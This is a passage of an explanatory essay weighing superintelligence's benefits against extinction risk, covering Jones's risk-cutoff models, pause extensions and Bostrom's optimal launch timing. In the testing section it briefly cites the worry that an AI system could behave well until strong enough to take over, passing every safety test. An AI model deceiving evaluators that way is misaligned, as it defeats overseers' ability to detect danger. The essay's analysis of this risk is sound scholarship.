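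They measure the value of a guaranteed future by comparing it with a gamble. If a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of early extinction would be better than that future, it is worth less than 60% as much as eutopia. They conclude that many futures that seem wonderful would be worse than this gamble. They add that thinking the gamble better does not oblige anyone to take it, since imposing such a risk on other people could be wrong.

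MacAskill and Moorhouse use a "common-sense utopia" as their test case. A hundred billion people live there at any one time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They describe several ways such a world could still lose most of its potential value. It might be too small, because a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a single flourishing solar system. It might mistreat digital minds, which could vastly outnumber people, if they were legally property. But if digital minds could vote, they could soon outvote humanity, and whatever is distinctively valuable about human life might disappear.

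The inhabitants might not notice such a flaw. Many past societies accepted slavery, and most people today see nothing badly wrong with farms that keep tens of billions of animals in misery each year.

A single flaw matters so much because MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of a future as many factors multiplied together. If there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a world with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 averages 0.82, but the product is only 0.1.

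One objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse is that they set the bar too high, because a future in which everyone lives as they choose is already about as good as possible. They call this view "easygoing liberalism" and answer that most plausible moral theories turn out to be harder to satisfy once spelled out. But their argument from scale has little force on the person-affecting view. People alive today lose nothing if nobody ever settles a distant galaxy, so for them the common-sense utopia could be close to the best possible.

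Moorhouse has also warned against reading the fractions too gloomily. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed would be far from barren, yet Moorhouse writes in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that it might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* raised a different problem: people do not agree on what "best" means, and whoever controlled the first superintelligence might have a cruel idea of it.

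In a companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) look for a way to resolve the disagreement. People who care about the good of the whole universe might be a minority, but they could bargain with people who mainly want comfortable lives on Earth. Since the two groups want different things, both might get most of what they want. The weakness of such bargaining is that someone could threaten to create terrible things unless others met their demands.

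The argument changes how much avoiding disaster is worth. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average surviving future has 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value of surviving futures would raise it to 16%. But people have some idea how to prevent a catastrophe and very little idea how to double the value of the distant future. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against trying to improve surviving futures, and proposes aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could find its own way to something near the best. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said of a good society shared with trillions of AI beings, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

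### How much of the benefit needs superintelligence

If people could have most of the benefits without building a superintelligence, only the remaining benefits would count in favour of taking the risk. The panel's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much people could gain without one. Under rapid progress, yearly deaths from the three diseases fall by 2 million by 2050. Under slow progress they fall by 850,000, or about 43% as much. American life expectancy rises by 16 years by 2100 under rapid progress and by 6 years under slow progress, or about 38% as much. These shares may be too high, especially the one for 2100, because the slow scenario doesn't rule out superintelligence after 2030. Some of the gains would also come from medical advances that don't depend on AI.

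Specialised systems have already done valuable work. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but it cannot do anything outside its field, such as plan a takeover. Amodei cites it as proof that AI can solve hard biological problems, but calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". General models short of superintelligence are also contributing. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that in September 2026 Anthropic's Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes.

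The public already benefits considerably from such models. The panel's median expert thought that American chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, although a minority of heavy users accounts for much of that average.

Other improvements depend mostly on people. Health workers wiped out smallpox in the 1970s without AI. Regulators could let trials use records of past patients in place of some new volunteers, or accept early signs of success where these are reliable, as Amodei recommends. Governments and charities could pay for better clinics in the countries where malaria kills the most people.

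Amodei would object that this misses the main source of progress. Narrow tools speed up particular steps, whereas a "virtual biologist" could choose the questions, design the experiments and invent new methods. That seems right for problems that nobody yet understands, probably including ageing. The case for superintelligence is therefore strongest for the benefits with the least evidence behind them.

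| Good outcome | Evidence | What it requires | Need for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster medicine and growth | Good: long-running trends, working tools and the panel's forecasts | Quicker trials, better health systems, and money for poor countries | Low, though it could speed things up |
| Radical life extension and abundance | Weak: experiments on animals and Amodei's extrapolations; the panel expects much less | Control over ageing, machines that do nearly all work, and a fair share for everyone | High for abundance, uncertain for longer lives |
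| A very large and long-lasting civilisation | Philosophical argument and physical possibility, with no useful forecasts | Survival, settlement of space, lasting freedom and, if the target is narrow, good values | Unclear, since people might get there slowly without it |

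## Weighing growth and longer lives against extinction

A cautious person could reasonably accept a 25% risk of extinction for the chance to live twice as long, yet refuse a 3% risk for unlimited wealth. That is roughly the result of the best-known economic model of how much danger the benefits of advanced AI would justify. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, presented the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

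The models produce a risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead is at least as good as stopping. According to the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls much the same number the "Faust parameter".

### How long to run a risky AI

In Jones's simple model, a society can switch on an AI and leave it running for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption (the goods and services each person uses in a year) grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that everyone dies. Once the society switches the AI off, the survivors keep the consumption they have reached. The best moment to stop is when

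v(c) = g/δ

Here c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. American estimates value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. These estimates are based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At $10 million a life, for example, someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying.

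Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. Another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10%, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so the AI stays on. But as people get richer, another television matters less to them and another year of life is worth more, so v rises. When v reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain and the AI should be switched off.

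How long that takes depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| Risk aversion γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
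|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people would accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies to become 55 times as rich. If γ is 2, they would stop after less than five years.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost of the first year is 12% of consumption, more than the 10% gain, so nobody should switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The same is true of any yearly risk above about 1.7%. A small error in estimating the risk can therefore change the model's result from 40 years of use to none. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the model, so none of these results is a recommendation.

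### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much people consume. Economists call this bounded utility. Jones summarised the point in the slides for a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". With γ at 2, his formula for one person's wellbeing in one year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Death counts as 0 and life today as 6. Doubling consumption raises wellbeing to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. Infinite consumption gives 7, only a sixth more than today.

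A richer version of the model uses this ceiling to judge even the most extreme promise, a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite at once. Society now makes a single choice. It either adopts the AI for good and faces one immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it and keeps growing at the normal rate, g₀. If the AI doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff is:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/(ρ − b + m))

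In the last bracket, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, b is the birth rate and m is the yearly death rate. Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1%, so they sum to 2%, and g₀ is also 2%.

With γ at 2 and v at 6, the first fraction is 1/7, or 14%. This would be the cutoff if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, since a 6/7 chance of a life worth 7 is worth the same as a certain life worth 6. The second fraction, 1/2, accounts for the ordinary growth that would make people much richer anyway, and it lowers the cutoff to 1/14, or about 7%. With γ at 3, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and the cutoff is 2.6%.

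The next table gives the cutoffs for different benefits. Jones did not publish the row for a risk aversion of 1.5, but it follows from his formula. The row matters because *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a 2024 blog post, puts people's measured risk aversion at around that value.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
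|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, wellbeing has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, as most people probably would, and treats it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ.

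A fixed ceiling may be too pessimistic. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products may raise the ceiling. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. If AI invents things that no amount of money can buy today, growth could be worth more than these cutoffs imply.

Other economists have reached far lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. They find that society should tolerate up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction with logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and about one in 87,000 if γ is 2.

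The difference from Jones comes mainly from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero for someone at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. If γ is 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or about $17 million in the United States. People's actual choices about safety imply a much lower value. With Jones's value of 6 times a year's consumption and the other inputs unchanged, the 0.28% becomes about 16%. Jones's cutoffs are therefore better founded, although in both papers tolerance for risk falls steeply once γ exceeds 1.

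### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, this raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer lives, since the cutoff would still be about 26% if the AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person with a 1% chance of dying this year from ordinary causes and a 0.5% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe has a total risk of about 1.5%. If the AI's medical discoveries cut the ordinary risk to 0.5%, the total returns to 1%, its level without AI. Extra years of life also don't lose value the way extra televisions do, because each is another year of an already good life.

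The argument supports a high cutoff only if the AI lengthens lives by that much. Jones's doubling is close to Amodei's hope of a 150-year lifespan but far above the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast. The table below applies Jones's formula, with γ at 2, to smaller or later benefits.

| Benefits | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 10% growth and doubled life expectancy, at once | 29% |
| The same, starting 20 years after society takes the risk | 21% |
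| 5% growth, and life expectancy up by a fifth (the panel's rise from 79 to 95) | 12% |
| 5% growth, and life expectancy up by an eighth (95 instead of the 85 expected with slow progress) | 8% |
| 5% growth and no longer lives | 3% |

The rows based on the panel are generous, because they assume that benefits forecast for 2050 and 2100 arrive immediately. Jones now expects delays. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argued that growth could "explode — but slowly", because the tasks that remain hard to automate hold back the rest. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Those bottlenecks might not delay the harms. If society takes the whole risk at the start and the rewards come decades later, the cutoff should be lower than in Jones's original tables.

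### Caring more about the future

For an AI that brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff falls if society discounts the future less. Lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. This is because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more, while the ceiling on wellbeing still limits the benefit. If society hardly discounts the future, the cutoff approaches zero.

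Lower discounting has the opposite effect when the death rate is halved. It raises the cutoff from about 30% to 91%, even if γ is 3, because future generations would live longer too, and their longer lives now count almost fully.

That 91% depends on the model's odd assumption that the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, which makes the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, a fixed number of people are born each year and society doesn't discount the future. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50%. Even this assumes that a world with twice as many people is twice as good. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* shows that if AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the accepted risk is 52% when every additional person counts equally,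 but 8% in a version where additional people count for less and less.

If births fell enough to keep the population on its old path, longer lives would add no value in the model, because it counts only how many people are alive and how well they live. The cutoff for 10% growth would return to 4.9%. Jones's formula can also describe people alive today, with no births and with 1% as the rate at which they discount their own future. They benefit from a lower death rate, so the case for accepting a risk of 25–30% is more natural on this person-affecting view.

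A high discount rate can also produce strange results. With a rate of 3% a year and γ at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept the certain extinction of humanity in return for 30% growth, provided that extinction comes at least 196 years later. If every year were equally good before discounting, the years after the 196th would make up only 0.28% of the future's total value.

### Rich and poor

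Because v rises with consumption, richer people should accept less risk. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, an American with average consumption should accept up to a 1.7% risk of extinction for another year of AI. Someone with half as much to spend should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. Jones explains in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024) that an extra thousand dollars is worth far more to a poor person than to a rich one. Poor countries might therefore be more willing than the United States to accept the risk.

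This is sound as a general tendency, but the exact figures fail at very low incomes. When γ is 2, the formula implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. That is plainly false, and Jones notes that there are reasons to think v cannot fall below 1. The argument also depends on poor people sharing in the growth. A farmer in Malawi who gets none of the profits has no reason to accept the same risk of extinction as an investor in California.

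The people most likely to make the decision are rich. On wealth alone, the heads of AI companies should be among the most cautious people in the world. If they consume 100 times the American average, then by the same formula they should accept a yearly risk of only about one in 7,000. But Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than other people, and Growiec and Prettner make the same point about company heads and political leaders. These decision-makers may also think the danger is small, or care more about a longer life than about money. In any of these cases, a decision that suits them could be bad for most of the people it affects.

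### Houlden's extensions

In Jones's simple model, growth stops when the AI is switched off. Houlden lets the economy keep growing at 2% a year without it, so society loses less by refusing the AI. With γ close to 1, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%. With γ at 2 or 3, the best choice becomes not using the AI at all. Houlden's assumption matters much less if AI brings 30% growth, because 2% growth is then a poor substitute.

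Houlden then asks whether it is worth delaying the AI by six months to make it safer. He assumes that the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and that the AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.27%, but only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Otherwise it slightly lowers that value. More cautious people, with a γ of 2 or 3, would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so their total risk is already small and cutting it by a tenth helps little.

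In another version, the yearly risk keeps falling throughout the pause. If it falls by about 10% a year, a five-year pause would cut it from 1% to 0.6%, and a thirteen-year pause would cut it to 0.27%. Houlden originally found that long pauses made sense only if extra consumption kept much of its value or society discounted the future very little. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, and the corrected results favour pausing in some additional cases.

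Both pause calculations depend on how quickly safety research lowers the danger, a rate that Houlden simply assumes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats that rate as the central unknown. In Gan's main scenario, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. Six months would then remove about three quarters of it, compared with at most a tenth in Houlden's example. Gan's figure comes from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the actual rate. The small losses from pausing that Houlden calculates are therefore weak evidence against a pause. Houlden adds that waiting is unlikely to help unless people invest in safety in the meantime. Jones examined how much to spend on safety in a separate 2025 paper.

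### One death in ten, or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

Jones points out a limitation that affects every cutoff above. Like any count of expected deaths, his models treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He accepts that counting extinction as worse could lower the cutoffs. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper went further, writing that this approach "massively overvalues options that risk extinction".

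Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain why a risk of extinction could matter more than an equal risk of individual death, even to someone who cares only about their own family. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between dying alone and dying with everyone else. But a family can outlive its members by having children, and it cannot outlive the species. Suppose an AI lowers everyone's ordinary risk of death by half a percentage point a year but raises the yearly risk of extinction by the same amount. A selfish person would be no worse off, but a family in which births always replace deaths would be, because the lower death rate would not make it larger and births could not offset the added risk of extinction.

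This weakens the argument from longer lives more than the argument from wealth, because the jump to 25–30% depends on treating the two kinds of death as interchangeable. People who would otherwise die of cancer would still benefit. How much lower the cutoff should be depends on how much worse one thinks it is for everyone to die together, and Jones's models include no number for that.

### Setting a cutoff beside a forecast

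Jones's cutoffs apply to a society deciding whether to use the AI, so they should be compared with the conditional risk, meaning the chance of extinction if superintelligence is built, rather than the overall risk. If someone puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence this century at 5%, and the chance that anyone will build one at 50%, the conditional risk is 10%.

With γ at 2, a 10% risk is well below the 29% cutoff for benefits on the scale Amodei hopes for, but only just below the 12% cutoff for the panel's forecasts under rapid progress. It exceeds the 8% cutoff for only those benefits that slower progress would not have achieved, and it is more than three times the cutoff for growth alone. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to go ahead because they expect different medical benefits.

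A risk below the cutoff may still not be worth taking. At the cutoff, going ahead is no better than refusing, and Jones notes that waiting may be best if the risk can still be reduced. In his models, only extinction counts as a loss. Someone who thinks permanent disempowerment is nearly as bad should add its probability to the extinction risk before comparing the total with the cutoff.

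## Deciding whether to launch soon, wait or never launch

Waiting might make a superintelligence safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these effects from a person-affecting view, asking which launch date would be best for people already alive. He leaves future generations for later work.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient will probably die within months. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because refusing superintelligence isn't safe either. Everyone alive would still eventually die of something else.

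### Now or never

Bostrom's first calculation allows only two choices, launching at once or never. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, roughly the gap between a world life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and so give people another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

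(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. A 3% chance of success is enough, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

The general version uses the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (m₀) and after a successful launch (m₁), and the quality of a year of life in each case (q₀ and q₁). A constant yearly risk of m gives an average of 1/m more years. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

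x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀)

The table applies this formula to three sizes of benefit. Bostrom gives the last two rows, and the first follows in the same way.

| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Quality of life hardly affects the cutoff if superintelligence defeats ageing, but it matters a great deal if superintelligence adds only 10 or 20 years. In that case, the assumption that life would become twice as good needs separate justification. The forecasters who expected longer lives and higher incomes expected almost no change in how people rate their lives.

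### How long to wait

In the next model, people can postpone the launch while researchers make the system safer. Safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, but 2.5% of people (one in 40) also die each year. In Bostrom's model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. A risk that starts at p₀ takes (1/r) × ln(p₀/P*) years to get there. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Then r is 0.105 and P* is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%, which the risk reaches after 9.4 years.

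| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when it reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough when safety improves very quickly. When safety barely improves, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

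One startling result is that people should launch immediately if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. Waiting a year would lower the risk by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people would die in that time, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch and lived for centuries.

That result depends on a simplification that exaggerates the harm of short delays. An average of 40 years left implies a death rate of 2.5% a year only if people die at the same rate at every age. Most deaths come late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, 0.4% of people would lose their chance of a very long life during a year's delay, but the delay would save 0.5%, so waiting is better. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.8% in the same formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The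 true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

### Discounting, quality and diminishing value

Bostrom then discounts the future by 3% a year, which makes the 1,400 years worth 32.6 undiscounted years and the original 40 worth 18.2. The cutoff risk, below which launching now is better than never launching, falls from 97% to 44% (1 − 18.2/32.6). If life after a launch is also twice as good, the cutoff rises to 72%.

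Each extra year of life may also be worth less than the one before. A coin toss between doubling your remaining life and dying immediately leaves your life expectancy unchanged, but few people would accept it. Bostrom uses an estimate of this reluctance from health economics, under which doubling the amount of life makes it only 67% more valuable. The cutoff then becomes 61%.

| Assumptions, each added to the last | Cutoff, now or never | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
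|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The waits come from Bostrom's tables and assume that the risk falls by a tenth each year. The cutoffs follow from his formulas, and the 97% cutoff applies only to the simplest version. The waits change less than the cutoffs between versions, but a large risk can remain even at the best launch date. On the last set of assumptions, people who start with a 50% risk should launch once it has fallen to about 21%.

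Making the future better has a limited effect on when to launch. Even if life after a launch were infinitely good, people who discount at 3% should still wait while the risk was above 34% and falling by a tenth each year. Their decision would depend almost entirely on the chance of living to see the launch and surviving it.

### Reaching the capability fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after the capability exists, because researchers can then study the real system, probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. In his examples, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months and 25% for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 10% in the first 16 months, but only to 8% after five more years at the 5% rate.

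The best pause is therefore usually short. If the system already exists and the slower of these schedules applies, it is zero at a 1% risk, 3.6 months at 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more.

The same schedules favour reaching the capability early and then pausing before launch, a plan Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the capability is ten years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work lowers it by 5% a year until then. If people could have the system today, their best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of the default date. In the model, as many people die during a year of waiting before the capability exists as during a year of waiting afterwards, but the later year improves safety much more.

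However, the plan is risky if the pause might not happen. In an illustrative example, ten years of slow safety work would reduce the risk from 20% to 12%. Hurrying and then pausing would reduce it to 10%, but hurrying and failing to pause would leave it at 20%.

Bostrom thinks a pause is most attractive when a leading company uses its technical lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts the current leader's advantage at a few months, which might cover only the first burst of safety work. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would prevent that, but it might become permanent. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance in a dangerous leap when the pause ended.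 For these reasons, Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Developers could use safety tests to decide when to launch, instead of fixing the delay in advance. In Bostrom's version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A few tests can usually distinguish a system with an 80% risk, which passes one test in five, from a system with a 5% risk, which passes 19 in 20, but they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

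Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. On the slower schedule above, it raises the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety improves by 10% a year instead of 5% in the five-year stage, testing shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk at launch, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still gain overall, because they no longer spend years delaying systems that repeatedly pass. But these results depend on the assumption that a system's chance of failing a test is proportional to its danger. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a system could behave well until it was strong enough to take over, and such a system would pass every test.

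### Who gains from haste and who from delay

In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A healthy 20-year-old therefore loses almost nothing by waiting a year, and should want to wait while the launch risk is still falling. Someone with an average of eight years left has about a 12.5% chance of dying each year. If the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, that person should want to launch as soon as it is below 54%, while the average person should want to wait until it is below 19%.

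People who are poor, ill or miserable also have less to lose and may have more to gain. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore favour an earlier launch than someone who counts everyone equally. Bostrom says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Like Jones's argument about poor countries, this argument assumes that the benefits reach them.

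A different idea of fairness favours the young, holding that someone who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years. Early launches would then be much harder to justify, because they would risk young people's normal lifespans for the sake of years that hardly count. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive in old age because of illness, loneliness and lost independence, which a successful superintelligence could largely remove. Even now, many old people value their time highly. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

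These differences matter because the people who decide may not be typical. A short commentary, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, notes that Western politics is something of a gerontocracy, so its leaders have an extra reason to rush. Binder (2021) raised a related worry in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

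### Children, future people and the wish that humanity go on

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out most of what people care about. Many people, including Häggström, care about future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, either the extra centuries are worth almost nothing to them or, as seems more likely, they care about something besides their own lifespan.

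Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives. Grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but grandchildren may want an early launch to save their grandparents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This covers only relatives who already exist, not the children people hope to have later or the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive is gone. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he agreed that people have such wishes, but said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has postponed.

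As a simple extension, suppose people value humanity's survival as much as their own remaining 40 years, and expect humanity to survive if nobody launches. Refusing is then worth 80 years instead of 40, and a successful launch is worth 40 years more than before. The cutoff falls only from 97% to 94% if a successful launch would give people 1,400 years, but from 33% to 20% if it would give them 60. Valuing humanity's survival more would lower both cutoffs further.

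One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, which would probably have ended humanity long ago. The arithmetic supports this, since a 3% chance of success is enough to justify the gamble in the simplest model. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not endorse that view all things considered. He added that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to counting all possible people equally, and spend far more on present services than on managing nuclear waste. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, so ordinary politics gives little support to a model in which future people count for nothing.

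### Consent

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Patients decide about their own operations, but a launch would affect everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population consent first.

Bostrom answered a similar complaint from another reader in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that a calculation can inform the patient's choice without settling who should choose, and that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to launch. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the odds are good. A majority vote would help, but the interests of a 20-year-old who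 can wait and a person with eight years left would still conflict, because the same launch date would apply to both.

### What the 97% leaves out

The simple model behind the 97% cutoff shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy. Bostrom has said that describing the cutoff as a risk he considers acceptable could be highly misleading, because the model ignores, among other things, how the gains and losses are distributed.

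In this model, as in Jones's, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. A reader pointed out that, by this reasoning, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting a technology develop is not, and that the lottery would produce far more unequal outcomes. Both replies rely on values that life expectancy doesn't measure, so they are also reasons not to treat the cutoff as a guide to action.

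Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticised. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that haste follows from a particular moral view. Bostrom's paper states its limits clearly, but its abstract also says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) brought that abstract to a wider audience. When a reader predicted that people would quote the work loosely to argue for acceleration, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

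The model also treats death as the worst possible result. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* counts this among its biggest weaknesses, and gives a permanent victory for one's political enemies as an example of a worse fate that ordinary people can imagine. If a successful launch would give people 60 years, a 5% chance of 60 years as bad as ordinary life is good would lower the highest tolerable chance of extinction from 33% to 23%. Like Jones's models, this one doesn't count disempowerment without deaths as a loss. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%. That follows only if living under a misaligned superintelligence is nearly as good as living under an aligned one.

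### If the benefits are smaller, or a pause could deliver them

Much of the case for haste depends on the 1,400 years. The table below uses Bostrom's undiscounted formulas, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Extra years from a successful launch | Cutoff, now or never | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,360 | 97% | 19% | 8 months |
| 20 | 33% | 6% | 11 years |
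| 10 | 20% | 4% | 16 years |

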